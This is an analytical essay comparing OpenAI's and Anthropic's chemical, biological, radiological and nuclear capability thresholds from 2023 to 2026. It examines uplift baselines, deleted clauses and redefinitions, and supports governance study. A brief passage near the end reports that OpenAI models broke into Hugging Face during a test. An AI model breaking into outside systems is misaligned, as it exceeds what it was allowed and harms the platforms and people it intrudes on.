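# High and Critical CBRN thresholds: AI help for people with basic training, help for experts, and full automation

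## Safety frameworks, CBRN weapons and the idea of uplift

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer names abilities that would make a model dangerous and sets out the precautions it will take once a model has them. These policies address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, among other dangers. Few people know how to make such a weapon. A model that explains the relevant science, answers follow-up questions and spots mistakes could increase that number, or could help people who already have the knowledge make a more harmful weapon.

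Two of the earliest frameworks date from 2023. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) in December. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had wanted a guide for noticing progress in capability and planning how to respond. The practice spread in 2024, when 16 companies at a summit in South Korea committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

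These promises were voluntary, but laws have since added duties. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When it published that document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

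OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. High roughly means that a model can give people with basic training real help in making known weapons. Critical means that it can help experts make novel ones, or do the whole job with laboratory equipment and no human. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. At the end of October it was still using both levels, and it rated GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, High in biology and chemistry, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

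### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

High and Critical are capability thresholds, meaning that each describes something a model either can or cannot do. A risk threshold instead sets the maximum acceptable expected harm, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be.

Older industries routinely use risk thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI company could in principle write a similar rule, for instance that releasing a model must not raise the chance of a terrorist group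 acquiring a biological weapon by more than a stated amount. The paper found no company that appeared to have clear limits of this sort at the time.

Infobae reported that GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% on a test of biological-risk knowledge when OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, and that the company treats 80% as a sign of High capability. That score is a share of exam questions. Converting it to a number of expected deaths would require estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, how much the model would help them, what else would stop them and how many people a successful attack would kill. Nobody can observe most of these quantities.

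Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first decide how much risk it will accept, then work out which abilities would push the risk past that point, and rely mainly on tests for those abilities in day-to-day decisions. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but think that present estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base a release decision on, and that a hard numerical limit would tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates.

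*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that capability thresholds are the most common kind in developers' frameworks, and recommends making any threshold specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. In its 2026 legal document, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of CBRN harm and checks whether the remaining risk is within acceptable levels, but its account of how it accepts risk gives no figure for what is acceptable. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the safety practices emerging at AI companies are often out of line with established risk management and may even undermine it.

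### Uplift and its baseline

Capability thresholds for weapons are meant to capture uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's chance of success, or the harm they can do, compared with what they could manage without it. If a person succeeds with probability *p*₁ when using the model and *p*₀ when using only some baseline set of tools, the uplift in their chance of success is *p*₁ − *p*₀. A model that recites a textbook to someone who already owns it provides about zero uplift, even if its output looks alarming.

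Uplift then depends heavily on *p*₀, which developers set differently. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the High threshold for biology and chemistry requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. "Counterfactual" means compared with what would have happened without the model. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons concerns work that would otherwise require one of the world's leading specialists. A footnote to "otherwise" gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

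Suppose that groups of 100 people with similar training attempt the same harmless laboratory task, each group with different help. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Help available | Successes out of 100 | Uplift of the new model over this baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 5 | 20 percentage points |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 10 | 15 percentage points |
| Last year's AI model | 24 | 1 percentage point |
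| The new model | 25 | – |

The new model is the same in every row. It multiplies the success rate by five compared with 2021 and by two and a half compared with 2023, but barely changes it compared with the previous model. A developer who always compared each model with the previous one could release a long series of models, each adding a percentage point or two, and never record an uplift worth acting on. Using a fixed baseline year prevents this, but as that year recedes, the baseline becomes less like the world in which an attacker would act, where other AI models are easily available. A large uplift over 2021 is therefore compatible with a small effect from any single release.

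The two companies' baselines also belong to different thresholds, one for known threats and one for novel weapons, so adjusting for the two years between the baselines would not convert one company's finding into the other's. Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons includes no baseline year.

A baseline also doesn't settle how much uplift is enough. OpenAI uses the word "meaningful". The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this leaves it unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The wording does leave this unclear, and specifying a ratio would not fix it. An increase from one success in 100,000 attempts to five is fivefold, like the increase in the table, but it adds only four successes per 100,000 attempts, while the table's adds 20 per 100. Which of these should count as meaningful again depends on risk, that is, on how many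 people would try and how much damage each could do.

### Novices, experts and the things they might make

The word "novice" in the High threshold is slightly misleading, because OpenAI defines it as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic describes the equivalent person as someone with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Both descriptions refer to people with some technical training but no specialist experience, so a model that could not help a complete layperson might still cross the threshold.

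An expert has advanced training and practical experience in a relevant field. OpenAI uses the word without defining it, which matters because it covers a wide range of ability. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, for example, involves two groups that most people would call experts. The first is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The second is the specialists such a team would currently have to recruit, of whom Anthropic supposes there may be a few hundred in the world. The threshold depends on whether a model can replace those specialists when the team uses it.

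The frameworks also separate weapons by whether they have a precedent. A known threat is a weapon or agent that already exists or that someone has made before. A novel threat is a new agent, or a new means of causing harm, with no ready precedent. OpenAI gives a measure of how dangerous a novel threat must be before it counts towards Critical: comparable to a new "CDC Class A" biological agent. The reference is to Category A, the highest-priority group in a classification by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In CDC's *Bioterrorism Agents/Diseases*, the agents in this group pose a risk to national security because they

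- spread easily, whether by dissemination or from person to person;
- cause high mortality and could have a major impact on public health;
- might cause public panic and social disruption; and
- require special action to prepare the public health system.

CDC's *Category A Agents* includes anthrax, botulism, plague and smallpox. OpenAI describes the category as "high mortality, ease of transmission", which is narrower than CDC's definition. An agent can meet CDC's first criterion through either easy dissemination or transmission between people, so the list includes botulism, which is caused by a toxin and is not contagious. CDC drew up the list to guide public health preparation. It ranks agents by their potential effect on a population, and its criteria do not mention how hard an agent is to make.

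A weapon is harder to make if the work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Examples are recognising that a procedure is going wrong and knowing which departure from the protocol matters. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, a model that only retrieves documents gives little uplift, but one that can diagnose a failed step from a description may give much more. OpenAI's examples for the middle CBRN tier in its Frontier Governance Framework point to help with diagnosis. They describe information, similar to a conversation with a subject-matter expert, that enables successful troubleshooting and that a non-specialist would struggle to find in manuals or on the open internet.

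In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it trains its models to withhold from the general public details that a novice could misuse. It singled out step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting as risky in the wrong hands. It added that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one, and that its assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would use a model's answers to make a weapon.

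### Why CBRN testing is mostly biology

CBRN covers four kinds of weapon, but the tests concentrate on biological ones. OpenAI's tracked category is "Biological and Chemical", and a footnote to its 2025 framework says OpenAI will prioritize biological evaluations and use them as indicators for the whole category, because biological threats are potentially more severe. A High rating for "biology and chemistry" may therefore rest largely on biology. This is a reasonable use of limited testing effort if models' abilities in the two fields rise together, but the tests could miss the chemical ability of a model that was unusually strong in chemistry and weak in biology.

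In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities out of the categories it measures for each major release and into a list of subjects for further research, although it says in the same framework that nuclear risks are likely to be substantially more severe. One of its reasons is that a private company cannot fully study the problem. Basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but the extensive expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified. Another reason is that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, which are scarce and legally controlled, and better advice does not supply them.

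This reasoning fits nuclear weapons much better than radiological ones, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. OpenAI calls radiological risk related but distinct and says its nuclear work informs its view of radiological risk. It gives no separate argument for leaving radiological weapons out of routine measurement.

### How much harm counts as severe

Each threshold rests on a judgement about which harms are large enough for the framework to cover. Developers have quantified this judgement more than once, and their figures differ widely.

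| Policy | Harm to people | Money | Link between model and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | The model directly causes the harm, which would not have occurred without it |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | The outcome is out of reach with existing tools, such as those of 2021 |
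| OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | The model materially contributes to a single incident |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No figure | No figure | None stated |

Anthropic now refers to existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems instead of giving figures, and it leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents. For novel weapons, it describes consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

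From one OpenAI document to the other, the threshold for deaths falls by a factor of about 40, if "thousands" means at least 2,000, and the threshold for financial damage falls by a factor of about 200. The causal test is also looser, because a model can contribute materially to an attack even if it provides no uplift over help the attacker could have found elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, because one has to meet legal requirements and the other sets out the company's own approach.

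However, the upper two CBRN tiers in OpenAI's 2026 document repeat the 2025 descriptions of High and Critical almost word for word. An attack that killed 60 people would meet the newer definition of harm but fall far short of the older one, yet OpenAI uses the same description of what a novice must be able to do for both.

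## OpenAI's definitions of High and Critical from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI first defined High and Critical in December 2023 and has since changed what they cover for weapons once, in April 2025. Where a level has several clauses, OpenAI joins them with "OR", so a model that meets any one of them crosses the threshold. If OpenAI deletes a clause, a model that meets only that clause no longer crosses the threshold.

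### The four levels of December 2023

OpenAI's first framework had four levels for CBRN weapons: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI gave a rationale for each definition. It called its estimates of the thresholds from Medium upwards "speculative" and said it would refine them as research progressed.

A Low model was about as useful to someone creating a CBRN threat as textbooks and search engines. A Medium model gave experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat, for instance by supplying tacit knowledge. OpenAI reasoned that people could learn critical information faster from such a model, but that the risk was limited because experts "already have significant domain expertise and reputation". It didn't explain why reputation limits the risk, but presumably an established scientist has more to lose.

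High had two clauses:

- **An expert develops a novel threat vector with the model's help.** OpenAI's rationale was that even a weak novel threat is a leading indicator, or early sign, of catastrophic new ones, against which defences such as vaccines are much weaker or do not exist.
- **Anyone with basic training in a relevant field can create a CBRN threat with the model's help.** OpenAI's example of basic training was an introductory undergraduate biology course. It called this a major increase in accessibility that requires "drastic action", especially for biological and chemical weapons, which are less demanding in materials.

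Critical had three:

- **An expert develops a highly dangerous novel threat vector**, comparable to a new Category A agent. OpenAI wrote that a threat on this scale could kill millions of people and significantly disrupt public life.
- **Anyone at all can create a known CBRN threat.** OpenAI's rationale was that this would extend access to such weapons as far as it can go.
- **The model, connected to tools and equipment, completes the full cycle** of engineering or synthesis for a regulated or novel CBRN threat without human intervention. OpenAI expected this to enable attacks on an "unprecedented and massive scale".

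The rationale and the clause differ in scope in two places. The word "weak" appears only in the rationale for High, while the clause covers every novel threat. Because the highly dangerous ones fell under Critical, High covered everything from a nearly harmless novel threat to one just short of a Category A agent. For the full cycle, the rationale uses the phrase "significantly automating", but the clause requires the model to do all of the work. A model that needed a person for one difficult step would raise much of the concern in the rationale without meeting the definition.

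### The clauses by skill, threat and human work

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* distinguishes two ways a general-purpose model could affect the making of biological threats. It could increase access, by helping more people make threats that already exist, or increase the novelty of threats. OpenAI chose to test access to information about known threats first.

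The 2023 levels use both access and novelty. For access, the levels rise as the user needs less training, from experts at Medium to people with basic training at High and anyone at Critical. For novelty, they rise with the danger of the new threat, from any novel threat at High to a highly dangerous one at Critical. The full-cycle clause depends instead on how much work is left for a person to do.

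The table sorts every clause by these three variables and gives its level in each document. The last column refers to the Frontier Governance Framework, which has numbered tiers.

| User's skill | Threat | Human work that remains | December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Any, with no more help than textbooks and search engines give | All of it | Low | No level | Tier 1 |
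| Expert | Known | The practical work | Medium | No level | Tier 1 |
| Basic training | Known (in 2023, any CBRN threat) | The practical work | High | High | Tier 2 |
| Expert | Novel, of any severity | The practical work | High | **Deleted** | No tier |
| None | Known | The practical work | Critical | **Deleted** | No tier |
| Expert | Novel and highly dangerous | The practical work | Critical | Critical | Tier 3 |
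| Not stated | Regulated or novel | None in the engineering or synthesis | Critical (CBRN) | Critical (biological only) | Tier 3 (biological only) |

In its clauses about assistance, OpenAI does not say how much work is left for the person. "The practical work" is an inference from OpenAI's verbs. The model "enables" someone or "provides assistance", which implies that the person still has to make the weapon. Even under the full-cycle clause, somebody has to own the equipment and connect the model to it.

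### What changed in April 2025

The definition of High now has a single clause. A model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful counterfactual assistance that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI associates this capability with a significant increase in the likelihood and frequency of biological or chemical terror attacks by non-state actors using known kinds of threat.

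OpenAI's 2025 definition of Critical kept the expert clause nearly word for word and also kept the full-cycle clause. OpenAI again describes the associated harm as millions of deaths and serious disruption of public life, and adds that society has few safeguards against it. This description concerns novel threats as severe as a Category A agent. The full-cycle clause also covers regulated threats, which may be old and well known, but OpenAI gives no separate rationale for that clause in the 2025 text. OpenAI also removed the 2023 sentence about the massive scale of attacks.

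"High" and "Critical" also changed from levels of risk in 2023 to levels of capability in April 2025. Under the 2023 system, OpenAI scored each model before and after adding safeguards, and it could release a model if the safeguards had brought the score down to Medium. Since April 2025, a High model stays High however good its safeguards are, and OpenAI assesses separately whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI described its earlier practice of rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model as "flawed". A reader comparing an early rating with a recent one therefore has to check whether the early one was the score before or after safeguards.

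OpenAI said it dropped the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This fits the 2023 rules on release and further development, none of which depended on whether a model was Low or Medium. The limit for release lay between Medium and High, and that boundary remains as the High threshold. But in 2023 OpenAI had said the levels were meant to help it get ahead of escalating threats, and a level can do that even if no rule depends on it.

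Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, regrets the loss of the Low and Medium levels for a similar reason. He grants that one could call them non-functional, since by then every OpenAI model would be at least Low and any decent one at least Medium. But he had used the levels as a continuous scale from 0.0, for no danger, to 4.0, for a model that nobody should train further. He found that this helped him think about how models differed.

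OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to its research categories, for the reasons noted earlier. The new entry has a single description instead of the High and Critical thresholds used for tracked categories, so a model's nuclear ability can no longer make it High or Critical as it could under the 2023 definitions. The description covers a model that could meaningfully enable someone to create a radiological threat, or enable or significantly speed up the development of, or access to, a nuclear threat while remaining undetected. OpenAI plans to respond to such a model by heightening safeguards in consultation with the US government.

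OpenAI gave no reason for deleting the two clauses. In the twelve items of the framework's change log, it doesn't mention that helping an expert create a weak novel threat no longer counts towards High, or that helping an untrained person create a known threat no longer counts towards Critical. It also doesn't explain there why the novice clause now covers only known threats, or why the full-cycle clause no longer covers chemical threats. Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the log because it is incomplete, and he is right on these points.

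OpenAI may have deleted the two clauses because neither fits the new general definitions of High and Critical. High now means a capability that significantly increases "existing risk vectors", and Critical means one that creates a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector with no ready precedent. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, describes High capabilities as ones that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capabilities as ones that could open unprecedented pathways. A weak novel threat developed by an expert is too new for High and too mild for Critical. An untrained person making a known weapon is an extreme case of an existing pathway, so it doesn't meet the new definition of Critical.

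This is an inference, and the full-cycle clause is evidence against it. A model that makes a regulated agent without human help may be making something that has existed for decades, so by the same logic OpenAI should have moved that part of the clause to High. OpenAI could reply that making an agent without human help is itself unprecedented, but it doesn't make that argument in the 2025 text.

Whether the thresholds became stricter overall is also debatable. Mowshowitz considers the chemical and biological ones "strengthened", and one change supports this. The novice clause now has a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021, whereas the 2023 version required only "meaningfully improved assistance" without specifying a baseline. But the other changes to the CBRN clauses all reduce the number of ways a model can cross the thresholds.

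### Cases that no clause names

Suppose a model helps an expert devise a new agent that could kill 5,000 people. OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm begins at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so the framework covers this agent. Under the December 2023 definitions, the model would have been High. Today it isn't High on this evidence, because the user is not a novice and the threat is not known. Whether it is Critical depends on what "highly dangerous" means. OpenAI uses "e.g." to introduce its comparison with a Category A agent as an example rather than a minimum, but it associates the clause with millions of deaths. The current text therefore doesn't clearly assign a level to a wide range of novel threats that could kill more than thousands but fewer than millions of people.

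In practice, such a model may still count as High under another clause, because a model that can guide an expert towards a new threat can probably also help a novice create a known one. The most likely exception is a specialised biological design tool that only people with advanced training can use.

For models that are already High, the deletion mainly removes a warning. OpenAI had called weak novel threats a leading indicator of catastrophic ones. Without that clause, the definitions include no step between helping novices with known weapons and helping experts with something comparable to a new Category A agent. OpenAI did not give up leading indicators altogether, since the same document includes one in its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, the category for models that speed up AI research. OpenAI also says that models forecast to reach Critical need additional safeguards during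 development, and its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, can order a deeper study of any model that seems to be getting close. These provisions could provide a similar warning, but the committee decides what counts as close.

If a model can take someone with no scientific background all the way to a known biological or chemical weapon, it can almost certainly do the same for someone who has passed an introductory biology course, so it still counts as High. The deletion has moved this case from Critical, at which OpenAI promised to stop developing the model, to High, at which it may release the model with sufficient safeguards.

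The full-cycle clause may cover part of this case. If a model can produce a regulated biological agent from start to finish with automated equipment, an untrained person who controls both can obtain that agent without learning anything. Such a model is Critical today, as it would have been under the "anyone" clause. This is also an inference, because OpenAI has never presented one clause as a substitute for the other. In 2023 it justified the "anyone" clause by the number of people who could make a weapon and the full-cycle clause by the scale of attacks.

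The overlap is also small. The full-cycle clause does not apply to an untrained person who works by hand in an ordinary laboratory while a model explains each step, to someone without access to automated equipment, or to chemical weapons. It covers only "regulated or novel" threats. OpenAI doesn't define "regulated", but if it means legally controlled, the clause doesn't cover known agents that no law restricts.

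Some other combinations have no clause of their own:

- **An expert making a known weapon.** This was Medium in 2023. A model that helped only experts, however much, would now reach neither threshold. OpenAI's earlier rationale, that experts have most of the knowledge already, may explain why it was content with this.
- **A novice making a novel threat.** The 2023 clause about basic training covered any CBRN threat. The current one covers known threats only. If the novel threat were highly dangerous, the model could presumably help an expert make it too and would be Critical. If it were weak, no clause would apply.
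- **A model completing the full cycle for a chemical weapon.** Since biological tests stand in for the whole category, a model that is strong in both fields might reach Critical through its biology. A model that could do this only in chemistry would not fit the clause. A highly dangerous novel chemical threat, developed by an expert, could still count.
- **A model completing nearly the full cycle.** "Without human intervention" has been in the text since 2023, and OpenAI has never said whether a person who loads a machine or restarts a failed run counts as intervening.

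These gaps matter less if OpenAI applies the definitions broadly, and it does not always use their exact words. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's safety report on a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, describes the defined threshold for High as the ability to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". This wording does not require the threat to be known, so it would include a novice who made a new one. It also requires the harm to be severe, which the definition does not, and leaves out chemical weapons. It is only a paraphrase, but it appears in the report in which OpenAI announced that it would treat the product as High.

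### The tiers of May 2026

The Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for CBRN. Tiers 2 and 3 reuse the April 2025 wording of High and Critical, so they have the same omissions. Tier 1 is new and covers any model that offers minimal advantage over search engines and public information, or that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts". It combines roughly what Low and Medium covered in 2023, but does not restore the deleted clauses. A model that gives an expert substantial help with a moderately dangerous novel threat provides more than minor uplift, but still does not fit the description of Tier 2 or Tier 3.

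OpenAI added examples to each tier, whereas the 2025 definitions of High and Critical have none. The Tier 1 examples include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and unprompted troubleshooting of common failures. Because the Tier 2 examples also include troubleshooting, the tiers differ in who can act on a model's answer rather than in the kind of answer it gives. Some Tier 1 information needs an expert to interpret it, while Tier 2 help is close to a conversation with a specialist and lets a non-specialist solve the problem.

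The examples for Tier 3 don't match its definition. One is the "discovery of novel agents", with no mention of how dangerous they are. Read alone, it would cover the weak novel threats that OpenAI removed from High in 2025 and place them a level higher. Another is a model that autonomously carries out a whole sequence of design, acquisition, production and deployment. The definition requires only engineering or synthesis, so a model could meet it without being able to obtain materials or use the finished weapon. The definition presumably takes precedence, since OpenAI labels the other column "Examples".

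OpenAI lists attacks and accidents involving nuclear and radiological weapons among the risks that the framework addresses. But Tier 2 names only biological and chemical threats, and the full-cycle clause of Tier 3 names only biological ones. In the upper tiers, only Tier 3's general phrase about novel threat vectors could apply to a model that helped someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. OpenAI says it will continue to develop threat models for both kinds of weapon, meaning accounts of how someone could cause the harm.

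### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thinks the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. Both parts of the Critical threshold for CBRN do date from that first version.

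OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, gives two immediate causes, both unrelated to CBRN weapons. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, and there was preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Neither is a reason to rewrite the biological and chemical definitions in particular, and OpenAI may leave them unchanged.

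OpenAI appears not to have replaced the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework by the start of December 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model, for cybersecurity, and linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to the April 2025 page. The April 2025 version says that OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI seems not to have met that expectation, though it was not a promise.

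Four weeks later, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its safety practices during training, but did not say whether this would be part of the rewritten Preparedness Framework or a separate document. The April 2025 definitions remain current until OpenAI publishes a replacement.

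## How other developers and laws draw the lines

Anthropic's two thresholds resemble OpenAI's. One concerns people with basic training and existing kinds of weapon, and the other concerns capable teams and new weapons. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, California and the European Union draw their lines elsewhere. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes developers' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

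### Anthropic's current thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has one threshold for "non-novel" and one for "novel" chemical or biological weapons production. The company calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". This is close to OpenAI's High, but the two can come apart:

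- Anthropic counts help with obtaining a weapon, while OpenAI refers only to creating one.
- Anthropic's wording also requires help with deployment. Read literally, a model that could help a novice make a weapon but not use it would be High for OpenAI and would not reach CB-1.
- Anthropic sets a minimum for how dangerous the weapon must be. OpenAI's High clause has none.
- The word "non-novel" appears only in Anthropic's heading. If the definition under it is what counts, CB-1 includes a novice who makes a new weapon, a case that OpenAI's current High clause leaves out.

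A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that Anthropic considers the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons with potential for catastrophic harm. With the model's help, the well-funded team of recent PhDs described earlier must be able to take a new agent from design to deployment without recruiting a world-leading specialist.

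Uplift is ordinarily measured as the increase in a team's chance of success over working alone, but Anthropic's CB-2 threshold in effect depends on whether the team is about as likely to succeed with the model as with a specialist. Suppose the team's chance of success is 2% alone, 15% with the model and 30% with a specialist (invented numbers, since Anthropic gives none). The model would make success more than seven times as likely, but the team would still succeed only half as often as with the specialist, so the model would arguably remain below CB-2.

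Under the current wording, a model that speeds up experts' work, even greatly, also stays below the threshold unless it replaces a specialist. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic judged the model's uplift to be limited for people who could not otherwise develop such weapons. It was less certain how much the model might speed up the work of people who already have the expertise.

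Neither threshold mentions a model working without people. Anthropic has a separate threshold for automated research and development, and it lists weapons development among the fields where full automation could threaten international security. But for now it tests only for the automation of AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. It will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. A model that automated only weapons research would fit the threshold's general description but meet neither criterion, so in practice the policy has no equivalent of OpenAI's full-cycle clause.

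### How the two thresholds changed

CB-1 and CB-2 replaced CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, which covered all four kinds of weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes CBRN-3 in almost the same words as CB-1, but without any minimum level of damage. Under this policy, Anthropic would compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. In both cases, the attackers would have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

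Anthropic admitted in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice. It published the definition but not its more detailed list of specific capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It considered the list sensitive and planned to share it with bodies such as government AI safety institutes.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from both thresholds. The lower threshold now requires the potential for catastrophic damage, and no longer includes its 2023 baseline or the assumptions about time and funding. The narrower range of weapons and the damage requirement make the thresholds harder to reach. Dropping the baseline could make the lower one easier or harder to reach, depending on what Anthropic now compares a model with. In its announcement, Anthropic explained why it restructured the policy but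 did not discuss these changes to the definitions.

The upper threshold has changed more. Anthropic introduced CBRN-4 in March 2025 and has since reworded it twice.

| In force from | Whom the model helps | What the model must do | Minimum harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Substantially uplift their ability to develop CBRN weapons | None stated | The world of 2023 |
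| February 2026 | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Significantly help them create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons | Far beyond COVID-19 | None stated |
| May 2026 | A well-resourced team | Replace a world-leading specialist in developing a novel weapon | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) made the threshold easier to cross in one respect, because a model could now cross it by helping a private group rather than a state. But it also made the threshold much harder to cross by requiring harm "far beyond" that of COVID-19. COVID-19 killed millions of people, so a weapon that would kill a few million would not meet this requirement. OpenAI's Critical level, which OpenAI associates with millions of deaths, would plausibly include such a weapon.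 The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy would also have included it, and had listed a substantial acceleration of existing processes as one way for a model to cross the threshold.

Anthropic called the May change a "clarification", but it altered both parts of the threshold. It lowered the minimum harm to the scale of COVID-19, which brings more weapons within the threshold, but raised the standard for the model's contribution from significant help to replacing a leading specialist. It also moved the novelty requirement from the heading into the definition.

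A model can therefore cross the threshold as worded in February but not as worded in May, or the reverse. Suppose a model greatly speeds up an expert team's work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but the team still needs its specialist. That model crosses only the February threshold. A model that replaces the specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 crosses only the May threshold.

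### Did Anthropic move the threshold to avoid crossing it?

A company that can rewrite a threshold as its models approach it can put off crossing it indefinitely. Anthropic's own account gives this objection some support. In February 2026, the company said that its models had clearly approached its policy's thresholds in some cases, that it was substantially uncertain whether they had passed them, and that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels.

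Anthropic explained that the old system had failed in two ways. First, tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they did not provide the clear public evidence that Anthropic had hoped to use to persuade governments and other companies to act. Second, the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND says that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require government help. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy.

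This explains why Anthropic changed what it promised to do after a threshold is crossed, but not why it changed the definition of the threshold. Uncertain tests are a reason to make the definition more precise, and harm "far beyond" COVID-19 is not obviously easier to test for than uplift to a state programme.

Anthropic said the new wording in its May revision would "better track the threat model of concern". In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published two days later, it printed the old and new definitions side by side. It called the change a clarification of what it had always intended, and said its earlier arguments that particular models had not crossed the old threshold would also show they had not crossed the new one.

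The 2025 policy's main definition of CBRN-4 refers to state programmes, but an appendix gives a working definition in which a model lets a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. The May 2026 threshold also starts with a team of recent PhDs and concerns whether a model can supply the expertise they lack, so it is closer to the 2025 working definition than to the February wording it replaced. It may also be easier to reach, because the team has to make up for one missing specialist rather than match a whole world-class programme.

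Anthropic's verdict on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.8, also suggests that the company was already thinking about specialists. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below the threshold because of the model's limitations in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and deciding which hypotheses to pursue. These limitations are good reasons to doubt that a model can replace a leading specialist, but weaker reasons to doubt that it can significantly help a team with expert backing, which can supply some of the judgement itself. So Anthropic's claim about its intention is credible, but the February text did not express that intention, and the old verdict is easier to defend under the new text.

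Anthropic says the May revision made no difference to Opus 4.8, because the company considered that model weaker than one it had already placed below the threshold. But this assurance covers the arguments in past system cards and does not imply that a stronger model would be classified the same way under both definitions. To answer the objection for later models, Anthropic would have to assess them against the February definition as well.

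Anthropic has also weakened the consequences of crossing its upper threshold, which reduces the incentive to avoid a crossing. In 2025, it expected that threshold, CBRN-4, to require stricter safeguards, called ASL-4, which it had not yet specified. Since February 2026, it has planned to apply protections at least as strong as those for the lower threshold to a wider range of uses, and to share policy recommendations with governments. It now recommends the stricter standard for the whole industry but does not promise to follow it alone.

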